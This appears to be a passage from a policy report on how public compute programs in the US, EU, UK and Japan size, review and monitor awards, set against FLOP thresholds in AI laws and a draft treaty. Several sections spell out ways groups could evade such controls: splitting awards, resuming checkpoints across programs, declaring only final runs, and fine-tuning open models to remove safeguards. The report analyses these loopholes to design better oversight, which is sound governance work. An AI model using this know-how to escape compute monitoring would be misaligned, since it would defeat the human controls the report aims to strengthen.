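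NAIRR reviewers pay particular attention to the estimate of how much compute a project needs. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, tell applicants that a reviewer is "effectively grading a math problem". One of their examples of a bad request is for 18,000 node-hours on a machine with four GPUs per node, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants cite earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours each, but don't explain how they got from those figures to the total. A good example lists 200 training runs, divides them among four tasks and calculates the request from the measured compute use of an earlier run.

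NAIRR Pilot's *Generalized Resource Estimation* explains the method using the example of a team that wants to fine-tune a language model, or train it a little further on new data. The model has 7 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the team has 50,000 training examples. In a short test, two GPUs process 30 examples a second, so each run takes 0.46 hours and three runs use about 2.8 GPU-hours. Testing the results adds 0.75, and a 25 per cent allowance for mistakes and repeats brings the total to 4.44 GPU-hours.

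An inspector could check a project against an estimate like this, which describes the model, the data and the number of runs. If the project later used 400 GPU-hours, the operator would have good reason to ask why. The guide doesn't require a total in FLOP, but the estimate already contains much of the information needed to calculate one.

### Buying time on ABCI

ABCI mostly sells its computing. A user group buys points and spends them as its jobs run. The contract's checks cover the organisation, its users and export control. Proposals for ordinary paid use don't seem to compete on scientific merit, so a paying customer may never have to persuade an expert that a project needs the computing it uses.

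Payment discourages waste, which is much of what merit review does in other programs. But it wouldn't deter a well-funded company or a government agency, the groups most able to attempt a forbidden training run. If an agreement relied on ABCI's current procedure, the people enforcing it would learn a lot about the customer but possibly very little about the project.

| Route | Amount | Review | Time to decision or access |
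|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical check | 2 working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical check | 4 working days |
| EuroHPC Large Scale | Over 50,000 GPU-hours; ceiling varies by machine | Technical check and industry panel | 10 working days after cut-off |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | Technical and scientific review | 1 month after cut-off |
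| EuroHPC Benchmark and Development | 200–4,500 node-hours | Technical check | 2–3 weeks |
| EuroHPC Regular | 20,000–1.8 million node-hours | Technical and scientific review | 4 months after cut-off |
| EuroHPC Extreme Scale | 100,000–3 million node-hours | Technical and scientific review | 6 months after cut-off |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 GPU-hours | One official | About 1 month |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 GPU-hours | One official | 2 weeks |
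| UK Innovator (closed) | 50,000–150,000 GPU-hours | Other applicants | 1–2 months after closing date |
| UK AI open access call (closed) | 50,000–1.4 million GPU-hours | Other applicants | At least 5 weeks after closing date |
| NAIRR start-up | Capped | Short application | 2 weeks |
| NAIRR research | No general limit stated | Two or more reviewers | Up to 3 months |

### The missing question about the model

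EuroHPC's science call emphasises "ethical artificial intelligence" when describing suitable work, but ethics isn't one of its three criteria. Large Scale applicants must show innovation and impact. "Impact" here means benefit, so a more capable model would probably score higher.

Some of NAIRR's focus areas concern safety, such as making AI more secure and easier to interpret. But a project that studies security can still be unsafe, and another focus area is creating open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Applicants must mention any export-controlled code and sensitive data they plan to use, but none of the six criteria covers what the project produces. An earlier NAIRR Pilot call had almost the same six criteria.

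The UK comes closest to reviewing applications for misuse risk. Reviewers for the Innovator route and the open call had to consider "ethical or responsible research and innovation considerations" and the applicant's plan for managing them. An applicant might use this section to discuss how others could misuse the model, and a reviewer might object if they didn't, but the criterion doesn't require either. It is broad enough that an applicant could write only about patient consent, bias or energy use.

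Suppose a university group asks the UK for a million GPU-hours to train a model that designs proteins. Engineering biology is a priority subject, the project is ambitious, and the group has used GPUs before, so it should do well on three of the four criteria. The model might also help someone design a toxin. Whether anyone considers that risk depends on what the group writes under ethics and which other applicants review the proposal. NAIRR or EuroHPC could assess the proposal against their published criteria without the risk coming up.

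An application form may include questions about matters the criteria don't cover, but the answers can't do much to stop a dangerous project unless they affect the score or give staff grounds for refusal.

### Graded access as a model for permits

An agreement could follow these programs in allowing small projects after a quick check and requiring a fuller review as the amount of computing rises. EuroHPC already aims to answer its smallest users in two days. Most users of public computers are doing nothing that a treaty's members would want to prevent, and a months-long review for each of them would quickly make the agreement unpopular with scientists. Quick checks for small projects would also let the few people qualified to assess dangerous models concentrate on projects that might involve one.

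EuroHPC's limits of 5,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours separate beginners from experienced users, and modest requests from those that would take a large share of a busy machine. Neither these limits nor those of the other programs were designed for an international compute agreement. The programs also differ in how large a request must be before it gets serious review. A company can get 50,000 GPU-hours through Fast Lane without a merit review, while in the UK's open call other applicants assess a request of the same size.

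Limits in GPU-hours also don't account for differences between chips. In Michael and Middelkoop's example, the newer H100 chip trains the model about twice as fast as the older A100. EuroHPC applies the same Fast Lane limit to Leonardo, which has A100s, and MareNostrum 5, which has Hopper chips, the H100's generation. Limits in FLOP would correct for these differences.

The UK's rules also make it possible to split a large project into small ones, because UKRI does not limit how many Gateway applications a researcher can make, as long as each stands on its own. Five awards would provide 50,000 GPU-hours, the minimum for the open call, without peer review. UKRI can also add 50 per cent to a Gateway award that is nearly used up, and extending all five would bring the total to 75,000. Limited supply and the priority for new users make this difficult in practice, but both result from high demand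 and could disappear as the UK expands its capacity. NAIRR also allows researchers to have several projects at once.

The importance of the light checks on small awards depends on what the agreement restricts. If it restricts only the largest training runs, a 5,000 GPU-hour award needs little examination, provided someone adds up the awards. If it also restricts dangerous capabilities, size is a much weaker guide to which awards need review. The fine-tuning job in NAIRR's guide needs 4.44 GPU-hours, so a Playground award is enough for more than a thousand such jobs. Most fine-tuning is harmless, but a team could use it to remove the safeguards from a powerful open model, and a review triggered only by size would miss this.

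The simplest improvement would be a better application form. NAIRR's resource estimate is the best starting point. Applicants could add whether they are training a new model or modifying an existing one, how large it is, how much data they will use, and the most chips they will run at once. Staff could then calculate the planned FLOP and compare the application with the jobs that actually run.

Applicants should also have to state what the model is meant to do and whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Applicants with small projects could answer a few yes-or-no questions, and a specialist would review only those who answer yes. ABCI already handles foreign ties this way. Like ABCI's declaration, these questions would depend on honest answers, so staff would also need to review a random sample of applications more closely. For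 large projects, a specialist should review every application.

The review of a project's danger has to end in a separate pass or fail. Under EuroHPC's 2024 rules, a proposal that scored below 3 on any criterion failed, whatever its other scores. An agreement could treat danger the same way, so that scientific excellence couldn't make up for it. A lottery could still decide which approved projects receive time.

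The level of review should depend on a group's total computing across all its awards, including any at other programs. Otherwise a group could avoid stricter review by submitting many small applications. Review should also cover paying customers and the grant winners who now skip evaluation, because paying for computing or having won a grant doesn't make a training run safer.

Finally, the UK's trial month could apply to every large project, whether or not the team is new. Operators would release part of the award, compare the first jobs with the application, and release more only if the two matched. A team could still run the approved jobs for a month and then start a different run, so operators would need to repeat the comparison at later stages.

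## How large the awards are compared with training thresholds

A small award on H100-class chips provides about 10²² FLOP, the unit in which laws and treaty proposals set their limits, and the largest provides about 10²⁵. The largest training run with a public estimate used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, so no public award comes close to supporting a frontier training run. Several awards are still large enough for a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which one detailed draft of an international agreement would ban.

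### From GPU-hours to FLOP

The conversion multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that a job achieves, and the 3,600 turns hours into seconds.

Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and the GH200 chips in Isambard-AI are about as fast. At 40 per cent utilisation, one GPU-hour comes to 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. (AIST's published speed for ABCI is 3 per cent higher per chip, which is enough to round the result up to 1.5.)

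DeepSeek-V3's training run offers a check on the 40 per cent. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours on chips with the same arithmetic speed as the H100, which the formula converts to 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which is V3 with some further training. DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit, so the close match is partly luck, but 40 per cent seems to be in the right range. A university group running unfamiliar code might reach only 20 per cent, which would halve its FLOP.

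The type of chip matters more than the utilisation. Takano and colleagues give a combined speed of 300 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for the 960 A100s in the previous version of ABCI, or about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ each. An A100, the chip in Italy's Leonardo, therefore does about a third as much computation per hour as an H100.

The number of FLOP in each GPU-hour also depends on numerical precision. An H100 can do twice as many operations per second if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, and developers now do part of their training this way. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 per cent utilisation when they estimate the cost of training runs on a newer Nvidia chip. If an agreement counts operations equally regardless of precision, making the same assumptions for an H100 multiplies the FLOP in each GPU-hour by 2.5.

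| Chip and arithmetic | Peak operations per second | Utilisation | FLOP per GPU-hour | GPU-hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 16-bit | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 40% | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 million |
| H100 or GH200, 16-bit | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 40% | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 700,000 |
| H100 or GH200, 8-bit | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 50% | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ | 280,000 |

The number of FLOP in a GPU-hour can thus differ eightfold between machines that EuroHPC offers under the same access mode. Newer chips will widen the range. AMD rates the MI355X, the chip in Cambridge's Zenith, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so even in 16-bit it would match the bottom row.

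### The awards in FLOP

The next table converts the main awards to FLOP, using the middle rate of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. The figures are for a team that puts its entire award into one training run, which few teams do.

| Award or machine | GPU-hours | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 | 7.1 × 10²¹ |
| UK Gateway | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| UK Rapid Access | 20,000 | 2.8 × 10²² |
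| EuroHPC Fast Lane, maximum | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| UK Innovator, maximum (closed) | 150,000 | 2.1 × 10²³ |
| EuroHPC AI for Science, maximum | 360,000 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| EuroHPC Regular, maximum on JUPITER | 880,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| UK AI open access call, maximum (closed) | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| EuroHPC Large Scale, maximum stated in 2025 | 2.4 million | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| LAIONsynthscale project, 2026 | 4.56 million | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |
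| EuroLingua-GPT project, 2024 | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |
| All of ABCI 3.0 for a year | 53.7 million | 7.6 × 10²⁵ |

On A100s, the Large Scale maximum of 2.4 million GPU-hours would yield only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The JUPITER figure comes from IT4Innovations, which lists a maximum of 220,000 node-hours per project. Each node has four GPUs.

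Actual awards have gone well beyond the maximum that IT4Innovations gave for Large Scale access. In March 2026, EuroHPC awarded 4.56 million hours on MareNostrum 5 to a project led by Robin Rombach of Black Forest Labs, a German AI company. The team will generate huge training datasets and test them by training models on them.

The heading of EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* gives this award in node-hours, but the project's own breakdown, about 2.9 million plus 1.7 million, is in GPU-hours. MareNostrum 5 has four GPUs per node, so anyone who relied on the heading would calculate 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6.5 × 10²⁴, and might report that the project breached a 10²⁵ limit it could not have reached at this rate.

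EuroLingua-GPT, a project to build multilingual language models, had nearly twice as much. According to the German science news service idw, it received 8.8 million H100 GPU-hours for a year from May 2024. The partners planned several models, so their largest single run may have been much smaller than the total.

Most awards are far smaller. Totals in Axner (2026) average about 62,000 node-hours per EuroHPC project since December 2021. The average award would have been worth 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP if every node had held four H100s, but many nodes had older GPUs or none. In the US, CSET's total for all NAIRR awards is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what the LAIONsynthscale award alone could supply.

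### The thresholds

Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines on the Act treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model capable of producing text, images or video is general-purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

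Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft agreement would not restrict training runs below 10²² FLOP, would require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and would ban anything larger. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and that a limit set too high would do far more damage than one set too low.

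| Threshold | Where it applies | GPU-hours needed | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | MIRI draft: approval and monitoring | 7,000 | 7 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP | EU guidelines: general-purpose models | 70,000 | 3 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI draft: ban | 700,000 | 1 month |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act: systemic risk | 7 million | 10 months |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York: frontier models | 70 million | 8 years |

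The MIRI draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster could not realistically carry out a banned run. But they would pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days, so the limit would do little to enforce the lower threshold.

### The frontier in late 2026

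The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in September 2026 it still listed this as the largest known run. OpenAI had probably passed it by then. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations.

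The two reports are consistent. At the rate used above, 100,000 H100s would take almost ten months to perform 10²⁷ operations, and newer chips could do it in a few months. Isambard-AI would need nearly 15 years. The largest award in the UK's open call could supply about one five-hundredth of those operations.

Compute figures for company models are often rough. When Epoch AI compiled its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, several developers had published too little for a direct calculation, so Epoch AI estimated their compute from the models' performance. An agreement would need better figures, since a developer could dispute any such estimate. Operators of public machines could supply much better figures for the jobs they run, because they record how long each job runs and on how many chips.

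Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, this compute would grow more than 600-fold in four years. The UK plans to expand its whole program twentyfold by 2030, so its awards will probably fall further behind frontier training runs.

### How the choice of threshold changes the answer

A full year on either Isambard-AI or ABCI would fall short of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit at that level would not require counting individual awards on those machines. Europe's largest machines would still need monitoring. The Council of the EU says the most advanced AI Factories will have up to 25,000 advanced processors, enough only for "middle-range" models. But 25,000 H100s could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and would pass California's 10²⁶ threshold in about four months.

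A few exceptional awards could reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. EuroLingua-GPT's hours would have been enough to cross it in one run. The prize in EuroHPC JU's 2026 competition, a year's use of up to 2.5 per cent of its capacity, might also be enough. If all of EuroHPC JU's GPUs were as fast as an H100, the prize would provide up to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the 30,000 GPUs it had in January, and up to 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP once the next 27,000 arrive.

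A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would affect the ordinary access modes. The UK could no longer let one project use 1.4 million GPU-hours to train a single model, because the run would exceed the limit halfway through. A run under Large Scale access could also exceed it, though a company using A100s could use three times as many GPU-hours before doing so.

The monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP would affect almost all award recipients. It equals about 7,000 GPU-hours, which is more than a Playground award but less than a Gateway award, the UK's smallest. A newcomer who used a whole Gateway award on one training run would need approval from the agreement's authorities as well as from the one official who reviews Gateway applications.

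Awards may still pose risks even though they are a tiny fraction of the compute used at the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and they describe it and DeepSeek-R1 as near the frontier of 2025. The LAIONsynthscale award could supply more compute than either model required. A public program can therefore provide enough compute to train a model that would have been impressive a year or so earlier, if the team has the data and the skill.

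### An award is not a training run

These comparisons all treat an award as one run, but programs limit only the total hours and let the team divide them among runs. Michael and Middelkoop's example of a good NAIRR request includes 200 training runs, which need 50,000 GPU-hours in total on Nvidia chips. At the H100 rate, that is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, well above MIRI's monitoring threshold. Each run averages 250 GPU-hours, or 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, nearly thirty times smaller than the threshold. The size of the award would not show whether the team had made 200 small runs or one large one.

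Companies also spend much of their compute on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but thinks GPT-5 probably needed more once experiments are included. A treaty limit on single runs would leave out this experimental compute, while a program's limit on total hours includes it. The program's limit is therefore stricter for an honest research group, which needs many attempts, than for anyone who arrives with a tested design and wants to run it once.

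Limits on the rate of use don't close this gap. The guidance for the UK's *AI open access call* subjects projects to usage quotas to ensure fair access, and Granted's copy of the Large Scale call limits use of MareNostrum 5 to 339,000 GPU-hours a month. But teams routinely save a model partway through training and resume later. At the MareNostrum limit, a run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP early in its third month. A UK team that spread 1.4 million GPU-hours evenly over a year would use 160 chips at a time and reach 10²⁴ FLOP after six months.

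An agreement would also have to define what counts as training. Nearly two-thirds of the LAIONsynthscale award is for running existing models to produce training data. This often uses less of a chip's speed than training does, so the award's true FLOP may be lower than the table suggests. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in a model's cumulative training compute, but Scher and colleagues' main thresholds are for training runs. If an agreement counted only the final run, a team could spend most of its compute on preparing better data and declare only the rest. The project will also release its datasets openly, so other developers will be able to benefit from millions of GPU-hours they did not use.

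### Nobody adds up the awards

Developers can combine large awards as well as small Gateway ones. NAIRR Pilot has no defined upper limit on a request, whether for one resource or several. It recommends using a single resource unless the work needs more than one site. Its example of such work is distributed learning, in which computers in different places train one model. Researchers can already run several projects at once and, according to Michael and Middelkoop, can also apply for supplements to them.

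NAIRR's hardware limits the size of training runs more firmly than its rules do. In September 2025, its federally supported systems included 1,360 chips of the H100's generation, spread over five sites. A project with sole use of the largest group, 608 chips at the Texas Advanced Computing Center, could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. That is over seven times the threshold in the MIRI ban but below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Hundreds of projects share these machines, but a government could remove the other projects whenever it wanted.

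The UK's open call did not limit how many applications one organisation could submit. Five awards of the maximum size would total 7 million GPU-hours, or almost exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. Peer review and the partial lottery made it unlikely that one university would win all five, but no published rule prevented it. EuroHPC JU restricts each Fast Lane request to a single machine, but its description of the mode gives no maximum for a company's combined awards.

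Because a partly trained model can be saved, a team can easily pause a run or divide it between awards. It can train the model until the first award runs out, then continue under the second, perhaps in another country. The LAIONsynthscale team, which includes companies and research centres, has already tested parts of its work on Leonardo, JUPITER and another German supercomputer. This is not suspicious, but an inspector who saw only the MareNostrum records would miss some of the team's computing.

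Adding up each group's hours would help, although groups can split, merge or change their names. Counting by model would be more accurate for a limit on training. Every project that started from a saved model would have to report which model it used and how much compute had already gone into it, and operators would add the new FLOP to that total. None of the four programs' published rules requires a running total of this kind.

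### Starting from somebody else's model

Developers first pre-train a model on a vast body of data, which uses most of the compute for many models. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems or do a particular job. DeepSeek reported that the post-training that turned V3 into R1 took about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5 per cent of what V3 had taken. The largest award on the UK's Innovator route would have covered that post-training.

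A team that downloads an openly published model benefits from its pre-training without using any of its own award. By the usual formula, R1's post-training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth of MIRI's limit for a banned run, although pre-training and post-training together took 4 × 10²⁴. The fine-tuning job in NAIRR's estimation guide takes 4.44 GPU-hours, or about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is less than a thousandth of the level at which the MIRI draft would begin monitoring.

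Both obvious ways to count the compute used for a modified model have problems. If an agreement counts only the new compute, almost all post-training on public machines would go unnoticed, however dangerous the result. If it also counts the original developer's compute, a student who spends an afternoon modifying R1 would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP before starting. The European Commission's guidelines instead generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. If another company had done R1's post-training, it would have used far less than that.

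Scher and colleagues warn that an innovation that made much better use of fine-tuning, or of the computing a model does to answer questions, would seriously threaten their agreement. A low threshold for post-training could cover the larger projects, but not a job the size of NAIRR's example.

### A fixed threshold allows more every year

Training methods keep improving, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP, or 700,000 GPU-hours, to train now would take about 230,000 GPU-hours in one year, 78,000 in two and 26,000 in three. After four years it would take under 9,000 GPU-hours, which a researcher could get through a UK Gateway award.

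At the same rate of progress, in about two and a half years a full year on Isambard-AI would be enough to train a model with GPT-6 Astra's abilities, and in a little over six years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. These estimates extrapolate from an average, and some improvements may work only in very large runs, so small projects may gain less. Progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

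An agreement could respond by lowering its thresholds. If it cut the 10²⁴ limit threefold each year, the largest AI for Science award would be enough for a banned run within the first year, and a full Fast Lane award would be enough during the third. Faster chips would also bring awards closer to the limit. A program that kept its award at 50,000 GPU-hours but replaced its H100s with chips two and a half times as fast would be awarding 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 7.1 × 10²². Its staff might not notice, because the number of GPU-hours would be the same.

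Thresholds can only be lowered so far before they cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, which is one reason they want to restrict some AI research as well as large training runs. Public programs support research of this kind. The UK's open call invited applicants to develop "novel algorithms", and half of the 200 runs in the NAIRR sample request are for work on more efficient transformers. Each of those runs uses very few FLOP, but a successful result could reduce the computing that everyone else needs.

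## Watching use and enforcing conditions, including on donated cloud services

Once a project starts, the machine's operator can see who runs each job, how many chips it uses and for how long. These records are good evidence of how much computing a group has done, but weak evidence of its purpose. Operators ban work outside the approved project, and they can demand information, stop jobs and close accounts. But none of the terms of use described below requires staff to check jobs against the proposal. For the services that companies donate to NAIRR, it is also unclear who would be responsible for checking.

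### What the operator sees

To use a supercomputer, a researcher submits a job to the scheduler and requests a number of nodes for a certain time. The scheduler records the account, the project to charge, the job's name, the nodes and the start and end times. Operators need these records to subtract hours from each award. The user chooses the job's name, so a job called "sea-ice-12" may not be a sea-ice simulation.

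ABCI has one of the clearest public lists of what an operator collects. In the November 2024 version of its agreement, AIST Solutions names three kinds of operational data:

- file information, such as the size of each file and the dates when the user created and changed it
- usage information, such as the type and amount of computing and the kinds of program
- performance information, meaning how heavily a program uses the processors, GPUs and memory

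For Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol's *Data Privacy Policy* lists accounting data, logs that contain traces of users' activity, and internet addresses with the times of connection. Staff at Discoverer, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Sofia, also monitor network traffic, according to the *Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026). Many centres measure electrical power too, which shows whether a chip is busy or idle.

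Scheduler records alone are enough to set an upper limit on the size of a training run. Suppose a project used 160 H100s continuously for 30 days, or 115,200 GPU-hours. At their peak 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and at their peak 8-bit speed at most twice that. The operator could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on that machine without inspecting any files. The number of FLOP actually performed is harder to determine. The most common measure of GPU utilisation is the share of time in which the chip is doing any work, so a chip at 100 per cent utilisation may be running far below its peak speed.

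An operator could also use file sizes to help detect training. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and several times more if the team saves everything it needs to resume training. If a project wrote a file of the same large size every few hours, the operator could guess that it was training a model, and roughly how big the model was. But AIST Solutions says it consults file information to keep the system running normally, so it might have to amend its agreement before using the information this way.

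None of this shows what a job is for. Researchers use the same software libraries to train a climate model and a chatbot, and the two can produce similar patterns of chip use. To tell them apart, staff would usually have to look at the code or the data, which operators mostly avoid. Discoverer's operator, a consortium called PetaSC, "does not routinely inspect user dataset content", according to Kolev, though it may do so if the law, a contract or a well-founded security concern requires it. AIST Solutions promises that its staff won't view users' programs, data or results without consent, except when disclosure is needed to run the service or a court or government agency legally demands it.

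Other operators have kept more freedom to inspect users' content. LUMI's general terms of use give it the right to access this content to protect the security and quality of the service, for instance when staff need to reproduce a fault (LUMI, 2026). ARCHER2, a British national supercomputer outside the AIRR, goes further and reserves the right to monitor any data or software on its systems to make sure that users are following its conditions. The limits on inspection are therefore partly policy choices that operators could change.

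### What the terms forbid

Users must accept an operator's terms before they get an account. The table compares the terms for Isambard-AI, ABCI, two EuroHPC systems and ACCESS. ACCESS is a separate NSF program that allocates time on federally funded computers, including some that also serve NAIRR. Its rules apply to its own awards, so NAIRR users of the same machines may have slightly different conditions.

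| Machine or program | Banned uses include | What staff may check | Powers and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI (UK) | Work outside the award; personal or commercial use; most cryptocurrency mining | Logs and accounts; information from users to verify compliance | Halt programs; suspend during an investigation; terminate; tell the funder or police |
| Discoverer (EuroHPC, Bulgaria) | Work or data unrelated to the proposal; military use; mining; resale of access | Logs, metrics, file systems and network traffic; data in special cases | Warning; cancelled jobs; smaller award; suspension or permanent ban |
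| LUMI (EuroHPC, Finland) | Any purpose other than the one granted; breaches of sanctions or export law | Automated monitoring; content, for security and quality; progress reports on request | Suspend or terminate without notice; claim damages |
| ABCI (Japan) | Any purpose not in the application; writing viruses; illegal or socially unacceptable acts | Operational data; reports on request | Cancel jobs or access; publish the fact; claim damages |
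| ACCESS (US) | Work that doesn't fit the project's stated goals; financial gain | Logged information | Suspend or terminate; report crimes |

All five sets of terms prohibit unapproved work, so an international agreement wouldn't have to invent that rule. At Discoverer, a team needs written permission before departing materially from its proposal. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* limit each user to the project they described beforehand, and ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) requires work to be consistent with the goals in the original request.

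The specific bans mainly cover ordinary abuses of shared computers. None of the five sets of terms limits the size of a model or what it can do. Where the EU's AI Act applies, Discoverer's users must manage the risks and keep the right documents, and Bristol makes users responsible for following laws on AI. A user could therefore train a dangerous model without breaking any of the terms if the proposal described the work and no law prohibited it.

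Programs also differ on military work. Discoverer bans the design and analysis of weapons and requires commercial customers to certify that their work is civilian. Isambard-AI's terms have no such ban and exclude only work classified above "OFFICIAL", the lowest British security level. This is consistent with the government's choice of defence as a priority.

Isambard-AI's standard terms also ban commercial use, although the government gives start-ups time on the machine and the Rapid Access route is only for businesses. The terms allow some exceptions in writing, so companies may have separate agreements. An inspector would need to see any such agreements as well as the published terms.

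Some operators have begun writing rules for AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. TACC, in Texas, makes users responsible for every process an agent starts for them and charges the computing to their allocation. An agent could easily launch work that nobody on the team had planned, and the user would still be responsible for it.

Operators can change their terms quickly. In spring 2026 LUMI gave all its users until 12 April to accept a new version or lose access. The main change made users responsible for complying with export restrictions and sanctions. LUMI (2026) treats its hardware and computing service as "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. LUMI must give two weeks' notice of a change and AIST Solutions 30 days, while ACCESS asks users to accept its policy again every year. If states agreed on a new condition for research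 computing, these operators could impose it on existing users within weeks, without waiting for their awards to end.

### How operators can stop a project

Operators can restrict access without first proving a case in court. LUMI can suspend an account without notice if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach. The University of Bristol can suspend access if it seems to the university or UKRI that a user is breaking the terms, and can halt any program when necessary to protect its interests or other users' work. ABCI's operator can cancel a group's access for administrative reasons without explaining why.

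Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, the centre handles minor breaches itself, while serious or repeated ones go to disciplinary procedures. Discoverer has a longer scale of penalties, starting with a written warning. PetaSC records confirmed misuse and may consider it when the same group applies again. Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, Chameleon, an academic cloud on NAIRR's list, can respond to a breach by cancelling the whole project and closing every login associated with it, including those of people who did nothing wrong.

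These penalties should work well on academics, who need computing for their next project and care about their reputation. They are much weaker against a team that only needs the machine once. If the team has already copied a finished model elsewhere, closing its account doesn't undo the training. ABCI charges double for use outside the agreed period, but its agreement sets no similar charge for use for the wrong purpose. A group that misused the machine this way might lose its remaining points, which AIST Solutions doesn't refund, and have to pay for any damage to the system.

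For an agreement, the power to halt a running job therefore matters more than the penalties, but it is useful only if someone notices the problem in time.

### Known cases of misuse

The best-known cases of misuse on research computers involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing large numbers of calculations. In 2014 NSF's inspector general told Congress about a researcher who had used more than $150,000 of NSF-funded supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoin worth $8,000 to $10,000. The researcher claimed to have been running tests, but both universities concluded they had not authorised the work. NSF suspended the researcher from federal funding across the government, and the researcher lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers. In February that year, Harvard found someone mining dogecoin on its research cluster and permanently barred them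 from its research computers. The public accounts of both cases include little detail about how staff noticed the mining.

In Australia, an IT contractor at CSIRO, the national science agency, altered its supercomputers in early 2018 to mine cryptocurrency for himself. He earned about A$9,400, while the lost computing was worth more than A$76,000. He pleaded guilty, and in 2020 a court sentenced him to 15 months, to be served in the community. The case is particularly relevant to an agreement because he helped run the machines. If operators supply all the evidence of compliance, their staff need monitoring too.

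Outsiders have also broken into public supercomputers. In May 2020 the operators of ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer, found that attackers had compromised its login nodes, the servers through which users connect. They closed the service on 11 May and reset all users' passwords and access keys before reopening it later that month. Centres in Germany and Switzerland, including Jülich, which now runs JUPITER, shut down machines in the same week. A European research-security team linked one group of attacks to cryptocurrency mining. The attackers used researchers' accounts, so their activity would have appeared in the operators' records as that of legitimate users. A government that found a forbidden training run on its public computer could therefore blame hackers, whether or not they were responsible.

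Cryptocurrency mining is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run would be, because it uses distinctive software and has no place in most research projects. A team with an award for AI research would be expected to run AI software on many chips for weeks, so a change in the kind of model it was training could look normal. The lack of well-known cases of forbidden training is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

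### NAIRR's donated services

Supercomputing centres at least run the machines that they are supposed to police. NAIRR also relies on services from private companies and non-profits, which Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026:

| Type of service | Suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud computing | IBM and partners, Microsoft Azure, Voltage Park |
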